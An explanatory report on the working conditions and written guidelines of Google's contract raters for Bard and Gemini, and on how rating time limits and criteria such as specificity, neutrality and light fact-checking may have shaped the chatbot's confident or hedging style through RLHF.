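# What Google's contract raters said about rating Bard and Gemini, and what it implies about the chatbot's style

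## How Google uses contract raters, and what a rating can do to a chatbot

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, at first only in the United States and Britain. Bard ran on a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to predict the next word. In Google's launch post, *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Hsiao and Collins (2023) warned that such models can present false information confidently. They gave the example of a list of easy houseplants in which Bard got the scientific name of the ZZ plant wrong.

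On 8 February 2024 Google renamed the chatbot Gemini, after its newest family of models, as Hsiao explained in *Bard becomes Gemini* (2024). Its underlying model had already changed. Bard began on a light version of LaMDA and was running on PaLM 2 by September 2023. Gemini Pro came next, according to *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on the first Gemini models. Workers who spoke to reporters in 2023 and in 2025 were therefore judging different systems, though the product was the same.

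Raters are paid to judge a chatbot's answers against written guidelines. Their employer is usually an outside supplier, not Google.

### From Search to chatbots

Google used raters for its search engine long before it had a chatbot. It was advertising for them in 2004, and Search Engine Land's *An Interview With A Google Search Quality Rater* reports that the programme was running by 2005. Google later said that it had more than 10,000 raters worldwide and that they must study its rating guidelines and pass a test on them. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Shares Information About its Human Search Evaluators* (2008) reports that Google sometimes showed evaluators two sets of results side by side, a format that chatbot raters would later use.

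Google's *Updating our search quality rating* (2015) explained that ratings help the company understand its experiments. Engineers change the system, raters compare the old results with the new, and the scores help show whether the change was an improvement. The ratings do not determine where any single website ranks.

In January 2023, two months before Bard opened, some of these contractors found chatbot answers in their queue. Search Engine Land, relaying a report by Insider, wrote in *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* that Google put this work ahead of rating search results for at least some of them. Raters gave the same month to the Bloomberg reporter Alba (2023), whose article *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, carried by Fortune, names two of the companies that supply the raters, Appen and Accenture.

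Google told Alba that it "is simply not the employer of any of these workers" and that the suppliers set pay, hours and tasks. On its extended workforce page, Google says it uses such companies where it lacks the expertise or resources in-house. Appen's raters earned between $14 and $14.50 an hour, according to NPR's *Google's ghost workers are demanding to be seen by the tech giant* (2023), and company policy capped them at 29 hours a week, which left them without health care or sick leave. The Gemini report describes a contractual requirement that vendors pay at least a local living wage.

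Google's suppliers of raters also change. Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the Dutch research group SOMO, used public sources to link Google with 15 vendors of such work, and thinks the list is probably incomplete. In 2024 Google ended a contract that was bringing in about 30 percent of Appen's revenue and moved the work to new suppliers. By 2025 the raters in the news worked for GlobalLogic, which Hitachi owns. No single workforce has rated the chatbot from Bard to Gemini, so raters at one supplier may not have shared the habits of raters at another.

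### One task, from prompt to score

Together, the reports from 2023 give a fair picture of a single rating task. The rater sees a prompt that a user might have typed, with two answers beneath it. Alba describes an Appen worker who had to compare two answers about the latest news on Florida's ban on gender-affirming care and rate them for helpfulness and relevance. Under the guidelines, the rater considers whether each answer is specific, current and coherent, and whether it contains anything harmful or misleading. The rater reads both answers, may run a quick web search, and picks the better one. Raters work to deadlines, which were a chief complaint among Bard raters in 2023. They can add comments before submitting the task and receiving the next one.

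This is a side-by-side comparison, and the rater's choice is recorded as a number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a typical scale of five steps, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Other scales have eight steps and allow no tie. Engineers commonly keep only which answer won when they are training a model, but they can average the full ratings when they are comparing two models. Google's Gemini report does this with a score that runs from −1.5 to 1.5. On an internal set of coding prompts, Gemini with the Pro model scored 0.19 against the Bard of September 2023, which is a clear lead but far from a unanimous one.

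*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that researchers usually have only the prompt, the candidate answers and a label for the winner. Google may well keep more than that for its own use. But the label alone doesn't show whether the rater was a pharmacist who checked the dose or a tired generalist who liked the layout.

### Demonstrations, preferences and evaluation ratings

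A company can use contract raters' work in three ways. Two are part of post-training, the stage after a model has learned from bulk text, when it learns how to answer users.

People can also write demonstrations, which are answers written or rewritten for the model to imitate. The model is trained to reproduce the demonstration when given the same prompt. According to Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, either experts write these examples or a model generates them and experts review them. Alba found that Accenture workers on the Bard project did very similar work, composing a poem about dragons in Shakespearean style one day and debugging code another. Of the three uses, this one affects style most directly, because a writer who adds a disclaimer to every medical answer is teaching the model to add one too.

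Preferences affect the model less directly. Raters compare answers, and engineers use their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The Gemini report explains that this approach is practical because, for many capabilities, it is easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

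In evaluations, raters compare two systems without knowing which is which, and the result goes into a report or a decision. Hsiao cited blind evaluations by third-party raters when she announced that Gemini Advanced, the paid version, was the most preferred chatbot against its leading rivals. Such ratings can affect a chatbot's style even if they never enter the training data, because a company that releases whichever version wins also releases that version's style. Google also says that it builds automated judges to imitate human preferences and uses them to guide development.

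Raters may be doing the same task whether they are giving a preference or an evaluation rating, since the textbook notes that the two-answer format is used for both. Outsiders can't tell much more about how the ratings are used. The designers of a rating scheme have to decide who rates, what raters are told to reward, and how to check and combine the ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that technical reports often justify these choices only partly or not at all.

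### How a choice becomes a score

The standard way to turn choices into a reward model is a formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the unitless score that the reward model gives to an answer to a particular prompt. It represents how strongly people tend to choose that answer. The score reflects truth only to the extent that raters notice and reward it, and the textbook states explicitly that the winning answer need not be correct, only better than the other one on the screen. The formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change the result.

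If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the gap is 1, and the formula predicts that a rater will choose A about 73 percent of the time. With no gap the prediction is 50 percent, and with a gap of 3 it is about 95 percent.

Training runs the formula backwards, from choices to scores. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers that differ only in tone, one confident and the other full of qualifications, and pick the confident one 73 times. The scores that best fit those choices put the confident answer about one point ahead. The reward model learns to score confidence higher without any instruction or guideline to do so, because a confident tone helps predict which answer raters will pick.

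RLHF can then turn a mild preference among raters into a fixed habit in the chatbot. Training pushes the chatbot towards high scores, while a penalty keeps it close to where it started. Engineers choose the strength of that penalty, which the textbook writes as β. If a chatbot can give only these two versions and starts by giving each half the time, the best trade-off with β at 1 is to give the sure version 73 percent of the time, which is how often the raters chose it. With β at 0.5 the figure is 88 percent, and with β at 0.1 the chatbot gives the sure version practically always.

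A careless rating does not necessarily do much harm. *Rater State Bias* describes the usual assumption that raters share a stable underlying preference and that their disagreements are noise, which averages out over enough labels. A rater who guesses at random only adds this kind of noise, but averaging does not remove a bias that many raters share. Workers' accounts of the same pressure pushing their ratings in the same direction therefore matter more than any story of one bad rating.

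### Sounding sure and being right

The manner at issue needs defining too. Imagine that someone asks a chatbot when the United States lowered its voting age to 18, and whether that was wise. Here is one invented answer, written three ways:

- "The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971. It was the right decision."
- "I believe the change came around 1971, but please check an official source. Whether it was wise is a complex question, and people hold many views."
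- "The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971. People still disagree about whether it was wise. Supporters argued that anyone old enough for the draft was old enough to vote, while opponents doubted that 18-year-olds had the maturity."

The opening version is worded confidently throughout, meaning that it makes its claims without any sign of doubt. Confidence in this sense has nothing to do with truth, since the sentence would sound just as sure if it said 1974 instead of 1971. The version that begins "I believe" hedges throughout. Hedging is wording that weakens or qualifies a claim, including small words like "around", disclaimers, lists of viewpoints and advice to consult a professional. The longest version states the date confidently and hedges the judgement, without contradicting itself. Similarly, a chatbot that sounds sure of its facts and noncommittal about politics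 may have one consistent style.

Calibration is the match between how sure a model sounds and how often it is right, and measuring it takes many answers. If a chatbot states 100 dates without hedging and gets 98 right, it is well calibrated. If it gets 60 right, it is overconfident. If it writes "I believe" and "around" before dates that it almost never gets wrong, it is underconfident. We can't use calibration to judge whether a hedge is too heavy in an answer about whether the change was wise, because that question has no answer key.

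Google's overview of the Gemini app lists confident inaccuracy among the chatbot's known limitations, but describes its range of viewpoints on subjective topics as intentional. The Gemini report also describes training that encourages the model not to take sides in controversies such as elections. That kind of hedging could come from a policy document even if no rater ever preferred it. Confident error has no such written source, which makes it more plausible that raters contributed to it.

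It is hard to learn from the raters whether their ratings affected r. Those who spoke to Alba did not know where the answers on their screens came from or where their feedback went, and Google maintained that such ratings do not directly affect its models. The raters' evidence about the model's manner is therefore limited to the conditions under which they chose one answer over another and what they had to reward under the guidelines. Evidence of whether and how those choices affected r has to come from Google.

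## Bard raters in 2023 and their time limits

Before 2023, most of the raters who later judged Google's chatbot rated search results and advertisements. NPR reported that they might confirm that a search for "carrot cake recipe" brought up relevant pages, or that an advert for flights did not appear beside news of a plane crash. Raters can often make such checks at a glance, but they have to read a chatbot's whole answer to find out which claims to verify.

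Insider and Bloomberg both date the first chatbot tasks to January 2023. But *Raters helped train Google's AI. But after speaking out, they were fired*, a June 2023 report apparently from the Washington Post, quotes Appen contractors who said Google began moving their work to Bard in February. One of them, Michelle Curtis from Idaho, said the change "felt very dramatic". For example, she said a rater might have five minutes to judge a long answer on how the Civil War began, which she thought was not humanly possible.

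Other raters described even shorter limits, from 60 seconds to several minutes per task, according to an Insider report relayed by Search Engine Land. Some said they didn't have time to research which of two answers was better, especially on technical subjects they didn't know, so they guessed. One described "three hours of research to complete a 60-second task", which was probably more a complaint than a measurement. Their guesses were not necessarily random, since they had seen at least part of both answers and formed some impression of them.

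### What Bloomberg's workers described

For her Bloomberg investigation of July 2023, Alba interviewed six current contract workers and saw internal documents that workers shared. The workers said their workload had grown and their tasks had become more complex over the previous year, while Google raced to catch up with OpenAI. They had minimal training, and some earned as little as $14 an hour. The documents contained convoluted instructions for auditing answers, with deadlines as short as three minutes.

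The workers had no specific expertise in the subjects, which ranged from medication doses to state laws. One example in the instructions covered the evidence a rater could use to determine the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A pharmacist might be able to judge such an answer from memory, but anyone else has to look it up. The right dose depends on the patient's other conditions and medicines, so the first number in a search may be wrong for that patient.

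Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes another task from the same documents. The rater received a user's question, the chatbot's answer and a few AI-generated target sentences with their sources. Google warned raters that the generated text might misrepresent the evidence or add information that was not in it. This task takes less searching, because the sources are provided, but more careful reading. The rater has to compare each sentence with its source and notice, for instance, when the chatbot has changed "may" to "does".

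Google told Alba that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone, presentation and other attributes instead. If so, a three-minute limit is more reasonable, since a rater can judge tone without looking anything up. But the guidelines also required raters to watch for misleading content, so they could not ignore accuracy altogether.

At $14 an hour, a rater earns 70 cents for a three-minute task. A rater who worked Appen's weekly maximum of 29 hours and did only three-minute tasks would complete 580.

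### Stackhouse's letter and the dismissals

Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater from North Carolina, complained about time limits under his own name in a letter dated 15 May 2023 to the two senators leading a congressional hearing on the risks of AI. *Raters helped train Google's AI* quotes the letter, in which he wrote that raters "are often not given enough time to evaluate longer responses" and that their exploitation could lead to a more dangerous product.

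In June, Stackhouse told The Register that a rater might have two minutes for something that would take 15 minutes to verify, according to *A.I.'s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (Meyer, 2023). He said the biggest danger was that chatbots could mislead people and "sound so good that people will be convinced that A.I. is correct". He was describing a risk to users, and did not claim that raters rewarded answers for sounding good.

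Stackhouse told Alba that "a type of AI" was flagging raters for taking their time. He gave more detail that September in a press release from his union, *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (2023). He said an automated system could lock slow raters out of their accounts, leaving them without paid work for days or weeks until someone dealt with the problem. Raters could release a task if they thought its time limit was too short, but releasing too many could also get them locked out.

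Google disputed that AI automatically flagged workers for exceeding time targets and said that Appen was responsible for all performance reviews. Appen did not respond to Alba's requests for comment. Stackhouse and Google may both be partly right, if the system belonged to Appen or was simpler than what Google would call AI. The workers said they did not understand how the grading worked, but a rater who expects to lose days of pay for being slow has a reason to hurry whether a person or a program does the flagging.

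On 31 May, about two weeks after the letter, Appen dismissed six raters, including Stackhouse and Curtis, citing "business conditions". The six had just received several emails offering bonuses for longer hours on AI work. Their union, the Alphabet Workers Union, filed charges on 14 June with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles complaints of retaliation for organising. The union said in *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023) that it had filed against Google and Appen as joint employers. Google called the dispute a matter between the workers and Appen. On 23 June Appen told the six that they would get their jobs back with back pay, according to the union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023).

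The dismissals help explain why other raters would speak to Alba only anonymously. The complaint concerned retaliation, not whether three minutes was enough, so the dismissals are not evidence about the time limits.

### What a rater can do in three minutes

Suppose a rater with a three-minute limit has to compare two 200-word answers. Adults read about 240 words a minute on average, so reading both answers once would take about 100 seconds. If choosing and entering the rating takes another 20 seconds, the rater has one minute left to check facts.

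A simple check means typing a query, opening a page and finding the relevant sentence. If that takes 40 seconds, the rater can finish one check and start another, but two answers of this length could easily contain a dozen claims worth checking. The table applies the same assumptions to the time limits raters reported, and to the 10 and 15 minutes Stackhouse said a proper check would take.

| Time for the task | Time left for checking | Claims the rater can check |
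|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | None, and too little to read both answers | 0 |
| 2 minutes | None | 0 |
| 3 minutes | 1 minute | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 4 |
| 10 minutes | 8 minutes | 12 |
| 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 19 |

These numbers are only illustrative, but with them Stackhouse's estimates look reasonable for a pair of ordinary answers. They also show why he singled out longer responses in his letter. If each answer is 400 words long, reading both takes 200 seconds, which is 20 seconds over a three-minute limit.

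A rater may not need to search at all if one answer is off topic, or if the two answers agree on every fact and differ only in clarity. Short time limits matter most when the answers disagree about something the rater doesn't know.

They also make some errors much harder to catch than others. Alba describes a prompt that asked for the best words a person could make from the letters k, e, g, a, o, g and w. The chatbot suggested "wagon" once and then "WOKE" 42 times. Any rater would spot the repetition, but a hurried one could easily miss that "wagon" is also wrong, because the letters don't include an n. A wrong drug dose is even harder to catch, since it looks like a right one until somebody checks it. We should therefore expect hurried raters to be fairly good at rejecting nonsense but much worse at rejecting plausible mistakes.

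### Target, paid allowance or hard cut-off

The effect of a time limit on a careful rater depends on what happens when time runs out. If the limit is a target, the rater can keep working, but the overrun may count against them later. If it is a paid allowance, the rater can keep working, but the extra minutes are unpaid. At $14 an hour, someone who spends ten minutes on a task with a three-minute allowance earns 70 cents, or $4.20 an hour. If it is a hard cut-off, the task closes and the rater cannot finish a longer check.

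The accounts from 2023 best fit a time target enforced by penalties. Stackhouse said that raters who took too long risked a lockout, which implies that they could exceed the target. *Google Bard AI fact checker gives damning statement*, an article relaying his interview with The Register, adds that Appen penalised workers who did not complete their allotted number of tasks in a given period. Under a quota like that, a rater could spend eight minutes on a drug dose and make up the time on easy prompts. Neither Stackhouse nor the workers in Alba's article described a task closing before they had finished it, though the article's word "deadline" might suggest a stricter limit.

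Evidence of unpaid extra time comes from a later report, AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. It draws on a survey of 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviews with 15 of them. A worker at Telus, another supplier, described a timer on RatersHub, a platform for Google's raters, and believed that anyone who spent ten minutes on a five-minute task would be paid for five. The worker's example was reviewing a YouTube video, not rating a chatbot.

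In the same survey report, a former worker on the platform Outlier said that on some projects a task expired at its maximum time, for instance an hour, and the worker received no pay for it. Outlier is not known to have supplied Bard's raters, and neither case shows how Appen treated them in 2023.

The survey suggests that complaints about time were common in this line of work. About 69 percent of respondents had jobs with "average estimated times" for tasks, and more than half of those said the times were often too short to do the work accurately. But the organisers recruited through social media and workers' own networks, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer.

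If the time limits for rating Bard were targets, some raters probably did check hard answers properly and accept the risk. Stackhouse's account suggests they were a minority. He said most raters just rated as accurately as they could in the little time they had, so a target would have affected them in much the same way as a cut-off.

### How strong the evidence is

The best evidence for the short limits is the documents that Alba saw, because they don't depend on anyone's memory or motives. In her article, Google disputes the automatic flagging but not the three-minute deadline. Still, "as short as three minutes" gives only the shortest limit. Neither Google nor the workers have published the typical limit or the share of tasks that had the shortest one, so we can't say what proportion of Bard's ratings were this hurried.

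The anonymous testimony is weaker because outsiders can't tell who the raters were or how many tasks they had done. It is somewhat more credible because Insider and Bloomberg each reported the same complaint, that raters had too little time for subjects they did not know.

Stackhouse and Curtis gave their names and risked their jobs, and their descriptions are specific enough for others to dispute. They were also campaigning for better pay and conditions, so they had a reason to emphasise how bad conditions could harm the product. Stackhouse's estimate of how long a check takes moved from 15 minutes in June to 10 in September, which suggests both figures are rough. He also appears in most of the 2023 coverage, so several articles quoting him count as only one witness.

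None of these raters could say for certain which chatbot had written the answers they were rating. The tasks Insider described did not use the name Bard, and Alba reports that one rater received an answer beginning "As of my knowledge cutoff in September 2021", a phrase associated with OpenAI's GPT-4. Google said it did not train Bard on ChatGPT data. A simpler explanation is that Google was asking raters to compare its chatbot with a rival. In that case, at least some of these hurried choices were evaluation ratings, not training data.

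## What the written instructions for Bard told raters and staff to reward

Google did not ask Bard raters to check many facts, and a rater with three minutes for a task could not have done so. In guidelines that workers shared with Bloomberg, Google told raters to look for misleading content "based on your current knowledge or quick web search". It added, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." Alba reports that this applied when raters were judging how helpful an answer was. These rules make the short deadlines look less like an oversight. A rater could follow the instructions exactly and still let plausible mistakes through.

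### Six points for helpfulness

The guidelines for judging helpfulness had six points, of which Alba names specificity, freshness and coherence. Under the instructions, raters also had to reject harmful content and anything inaccurate, deceptive or misleading. But accuracy takes more work to judge than specificity. A rater can see at a glance that "1971" is more specific than "the early 1970s", but has to know or look up whether 1971 is right.

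If these ratings trained a model, the specificity criterion would probably encourage confident wording the most. An answer with a date, a name and a figure scores higher than one that advises the user to check an official source, unless the rater catches a mistake. But the criterion wouldn't penalise every hedge, since "probably 1971" is as specific as "1971". Alba quotes no rule on which a rater should prefer.

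*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), which describes the family of models on which Bard first ran, explains why Google valued specificity. If researchers score only whether a response makes sense, they may reward a model for playing it safe. GenericBot, a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok", scored 70 percent on sensibleness, better than some large dialogue models. Google's researchers therefore had crowdworkers also label whether each response was specific. "Me too" scores zero as a reply to someone who says they love Eurovision, because it would fit almost any conversation, while "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" scores one.

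A measure of factual support can also reward vagueness. Thoppilan and colleagues defined groundedness as the share of responses with claims about the outside world that authoritative sources support. They defined informativeness as the share of all responses that make such supported claims. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 responses, of which 60 make claims about the outside world and 45 of those are supported. Its groundedness is 45/60, or 75 percent, and its informativeness is 45 percent. If it replaces the 15 unsupported responses with empty remarks, groundedness rises to 100 percent and informativeness stays at 45 percent. If it then replaces 35 of the supported responses as well, groundedness stays at 100 percent but informativeness falls to 10 percent. A company that rewarded only groundedness could therefore end up with a chatbot that makes almost no claims.

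The weakness of Bard's guidelines was how little checking they required, not that they rewarded specificity. In the LaMDA experiments, a response counted as helpful only if the user had researched it independently with a search system, found it correct and considered it useful. For Bard, a quick search or the rater's own knowledge was enough. The comparison is a little unfair, because the LaMDA researchers used their definition to test a model in particular roles, such as teaching, while Bard's raters worked through questions on every kind of subject. Still, Google already had the stricter definition of "helpful" when it wrote Bard's guidelines.

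### A wrong film date

Google's guidelines included an example answer to the question "Who is Michael Jackson?" The answer said that Jackson starred in the film *Moonwalker* and dated it to 1983, but the film came out in 1988. Google told raters that the date was "verifiably incorrect" but minor in the context of the question.

That is a reasonable rule for a person to follow. Someone who asks who Michael Jackson was mainly wants to know about his life and music. A rater who rejected a good biography over one wrong date might choose a thinner answer with no dates in it. What counts as minor depends on the question, though, because the same mistake would ruin an answer to "When did *Moonwalker* come out?"

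Such judgements become a problem if many of them are used to train a model. Suppose three biographies differ only in that one dates the film to 1988, another dates it to 1983, and the third gives no date. A rater who values specificity may rank both dated versions above the undated one. A rater who doesn't look the film up can't tell which date is right. Because the rater judges the answer as a whole, the reward model gets no separate signal that the rater tolerated the wrong date rather than liked it.

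We can put this as a small sum. Say that including a date adds g points to an answer's reward score, that a wrong date takes off c points, and that the chatbot's date is right with probability p. Compared with leaving the date out, the average gain from including it is:

g − (1 − p) × c

The chatbot therefore scores higher by guessing whenever p is greater than 1 − g/c. If raters award one point for a date and deduct four for a mistake, guessing helps only when the chatbot is right more than 75 percent of the time. If they deduct two points, the threshold is 50 percent. If they treat the mistake as minor and deduct half a point, guessing always helps, even when the date is certain to be wrong. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how leniency about small errors makes a precise guess more attractive than an omission. The chatbot could also have written "in the 1980s", which was true,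 but it would have earned less for specificity.

### A drug dose

In the lisinopril example, by contrast, a wrong dosage could harm someone. Popular Science says the rater had to judge whether Bard's dosage recommendation was true as well as helpful.

A model trained on careful ratings would learn to give doses that match the evidence. It might also learn to state them plainly, since the rater's job was to determine the right dose and an answer that only says "ask your doctor" gives no dose to check. Its confident wording would then be better supported than the *Moonwalker* date was. But this depends on raters finding suitable evidence and understanding it.

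Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked Alba why a machine that gives the weather forecast in Florida should also advise people on medication doses. She said the workers who have to improve it have "an impossible job". If she is right to question this, raters would need both better evidence for a dose and a way to reward answers that decline to give one. Neither Alba nor Popular Science reports whether the guidelines allowed raters to reward such answers, or whether a missing warning counted against an answer.

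### Hanna's criticism and Google's reply

Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute and a former AI ethicist at Google, objected to the Jackson example, telling Alba that it was troubling for the chatbot to get such facts wrong even if the inaccuracy seemed small. She feared the approach would worsen a known fault of chatbots, that they "look like they're giving details that are correct, but are not".

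Her objection is partly about how an exact date looks to readers. They tend to assume somebody checked it, so an exact wrong date can mislead them more than a vague one. It can also make them trust the rest of the answer.

In reply, Google suggested that some workers were rating tone and presentation, not accuracy, and said it deliberately used a sliding scale to get more precise feedback. The scale answers part of Hanna's criticism, because a rater could take a little off for *Moonwalker* without rejecting the biography. But if Google's engineers kept only the winner of each comparison, a small deduction that didn't change the winner would never reach the reward model.

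Hanna's worry is more serious where raters judged tone alone, because they would give a polished biography the same mark whether it dated the film to 1983 or 1988. Google could correct for this by having other raters judge accuracy, and it seems to have done so to some extent, since some tasks had workers compare the chatbot's sentences with their sources. The effect on Bard would then depend on how much weight Google gave to each kind of rating. If Google weighted presentation heavily, Bard would write smoothly whatever the accuracy raters reported.

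### The page for Google's own employees

Google gave its employees a different set of instructions in February 2023, about a month before Bard opened to the public. CNBC's Jennifer Elias first reported them. Google had unveiled Bard the week before, and its share price had fallen nearly 9 percent. Employees called the unveiling "rushed" and "botched", according to Breen's *Google Employees Have to Fix Bard's Bad Responses After 'Botched' Rollout*. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then asked staff to spend two to four hours helping to improve Bard. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Search, followed with an email that included a page of dos and don'ts.

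Raghavan wanted employees to rewrite Bard's bad answers as well as rate them. 9to5Google's *Google asking employees to help train Bard by rewriting wrong answers* quotes the page's explanation that Bard "learns best by example". Employees were to correct answers on topics they "understand well". Google offered them a badge for their internal profiles, and Raghavan wrote that their help would speed up the model's training.

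These rewrites were demonstrations that Google openly intended as training material, so its reply to Alba that ratings don't directly affect its models doesn't cover them. If Google used the rewrites as planned, the employees' page could influence Bard's style more directly than the contractors' guidelines could.

*Googlers urged to help improve Bard, its AI chatbot* (Goodwin) lists the rules on tone. Employees had to write politely, casually and approachably, in the first person, and in an "unopinionated, neutral tone". They could not describe Bard as a person, imply that it had emotions or claim that it had human-like experiences. They also had to avoid assumptions about people based on race, gender, religion, political ideology and similar categories.

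The neutrality rule is the most likely to produce hedging. An employee rewriting an answer about whether the United States was right to lower its voting age would have to cut "It was the right decision", and a short account of both sides would be an obvious replacement. But "The United States lowered its voting age in 1971" is already neutral, so employees correcting answers on subjects they knew well would have had little reason to put "I believe" in front of a sentence like that.

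So a single set of demonstrations could teach a chatbot to sound sure about facts and noncommittal about opinions. That would be fine as long as the chatbot knew its facts as well as the employees knew theirs. Otherwise, it could imitate their confidence without having their knowledge.

### Legal, medical and financial advice

Employees were supposed to give a thumbs down to answers that offered legal, medical or financial advice, instead of rewriting them. Hateful or abusive answers also got a thumbs down. Goodwin connects the advice rule with what the search industry calls "your money or your life" topics, on which bad information can harm someone's health or finances. This is his interpretation, though a natural one given Google's history in search.

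If employees gave a thumbs down to every answer that offered such advice, correct or not, and Google trained Bard on those votes, Bard would learn to avoid offering it. It might refuse, add a disclaimer or send the user to a professional. A thumbs down doesn't show which of these would be better, and without a rewrite Bard would have no example to imitate, so it would have to learn its particular way of hedging from something else.

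Google may just not have wanted software engineers to write medical advice, and the thumbs down could have sent the answer to somebody more qualified. The rule is therefore better evidence that Google was careful with these subjects before launch than that employees taught Bard to hedge on them.

The contractors in Bloomberg's report handled the same subjects differently. An employee who came across a lisinopril dose in February was supposed to vote it down and move on, while a contractor working from the leaked guidelines had to judge whether the dose was correct. If Google used both kinds of feedback to train the same model, the employees' votes would have discouraged it from giving any dose, while the contractors' ratings would have encouraged it to give the correct one. No report shows that the contractors received the employees' page, so their ratings can't be assumed to reflect its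 rules about neutrality and advice.

### Accenture's writers

Some contractors also wrote answers. The Accenture workers on the Bard project had to submit as many creative responses as they could each day, on tasks ranging from poetry to debugging, according to people who spoke to Alba.

Many of them were probably technical writers. According to the Alphabet Workers Union's page *Google Help Content Creation Team*, half the writers on the Accenture team that writes Google's online help had to drop their normal work in January 2023 for a "code red" project to help train Bard, which needed a very different style and pace of writing. The union was campaigning for recognition and against layoffs at the time, so it had an interest in describing the move as disruptive. But both its account and Alba's mention obscene material, which suggests that they describe the same project. Alba adds that the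 project ended abruptly for the American team after a worker complained to Accenture's human resources department, but some of the writers' counterparts in Manila continued.

Demonstrations strongly affect style, but these accounts cover how much workers wrote and what kind of writing it was more than the manner Google wanted. A poem about dragons makes no factual claims that need a hedge. Debugged code might need a warning about untested cases, but the user can at least run it to see whether it works. Many fluent answers written at speed might give a model a generally assured voice, but no Accenture worker is reported to have been told to sound sure.

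### ChatGPT as the standard to beat

Scale AI, another training-data company, also worked on Bard. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale had kept project files for Google and other clients in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The files included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. The manuals covered weaknesses in Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and explained how contractors should handle them.

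Windows Central's *To catch up with ChatGPT, Google reportedly cribbed OpenAI's homework* relays more of Business Insider's findings. Scale's contractors generated thousands of answers with ChatGPT and compared them with Bard's. Managers acknowledged that ChatGPT's answers were more effective, with better formatting and interesting facts, and offered contractors a 15 percent bonus for responses better than ChatGPT's. Scale denied using ChatGPT's responses to train Gemini or any other model and described the work as "standard side-by-side evaluations".

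Neither outlet quotes a rule about confidence or hedging, and both are retelling another outlet's report. Still, a contractor who wanted the bonus would have had a reason to add interesting facts, and each one could be wrong. Google had valued interesting responses before. Thoppilan and colleagues had crowdworkers mark responses as interesting if they were likely to "catch someone's attention", or were unexpected, witty or insightful.

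The reports about Scale also make it more plausible that the answer one Bard rater saw, which began "As of my knowledge cutoff", came from a rival model in a comparison. Bard could still have picked up the phrase from ChatGPT's answers. When Google first denied training Bard on ChatGPT data, in March 2023, 9to5Google pointed out that the denial didn't firmly rule out earlier use.

The phrase warns the user that the answer may be out of date. A rater in 2023 who valued fresh information would have had good reason to mark down an answer that contained it. But an equally old answer with no warning might have escaped the penalty, because the rater would have had to look something up to notice. A criterion meant to discourage outdated answers could therefore discourage chatbots from admitting that their answers are outdated.

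### Confidence, hedging and neither

The table sorts the instructions by the effect each would probably have had if Google had trained Bard on the resulting work.

| Instruction or task | Who received it | Likely effect on style |
|---|---|---|
| Reward specific answers | Contract raters | More confidence |
| Reward fresh information | Contract raters | More confidence, if raters marked down warnings about old data |
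| Skip the rigorous fact check and treat some errors as minor | Contract raters | More confidence, because wrong details cost less |
| Use evidence to judge a drug dose | Contract raters | More confidence, but with better grounds |
| Reject harmful or misleading content | Contract raters | Unclear: could discourage false claims or encourage disclaimers |
| Write in a neutral tone without opinions | Google employees | More hedging on opinions, but not on facts |
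| Give legal, medical and financial advice a thumbs down | Google employees | More hedging or refusals |
| Reward coherence | Contract raters | Neither |
| Be polite, use the first person, imply no emotion and make no presumptions about people | Google employees | Neither, for the most part |
| Write as many creative answers as possible | Accenture writers | Neither directly |
| Beat ChatGPT's answers | Scale AI contractors | Possibly more confidence, through extra facts |

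The contractors' instructions did the most to encourage confidence, and the employees' page did the most to encourage hedging. None of the instructions that reporters quoted called for rewarding a confident tone for its own sake, but the contractors' guidelines would have encouraged one as a side effect, because they rewarded exact details and required only light checking of them.

They also quote no rule for rewarding calibration. Such a rule would have told raters to prefer "I think it came out around 1983" to a flat "1983" when the chatbot was guessing. Raters can't tell from the screen whether it was guessing, so Google would have had to give them that information, or measure calibration itself by checking many of Bard's answers against the facts.

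## The December 2024 rule against skipping Gemini prompts

In 2023, some raters told reporters that they guessed when a question was too technical for them. Gemini raters at GlobalLogic could skip such tasks under their guidelines until December 2024, when Google removed that option.

The news site TechCrunch saw the internal guidance and first reported the story. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relays that report and quotes both the old and new versions of the guidance. GlobalLogic had passed on the new version the week before.

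| | Old instruction | New instruction |
|---|---|---|
| When a task needs knowledge the rater lacks | Skip it "if you do not have critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" | "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge" |
| What to rate | Nothing | "the parts of the prompt you understand" |
| What to add | No note reported | A note that the rater lacks knowledge of the area |

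The new wording is a little odd, since raters judge answers and not prompts. "Prompt" presumably means the whole task here.

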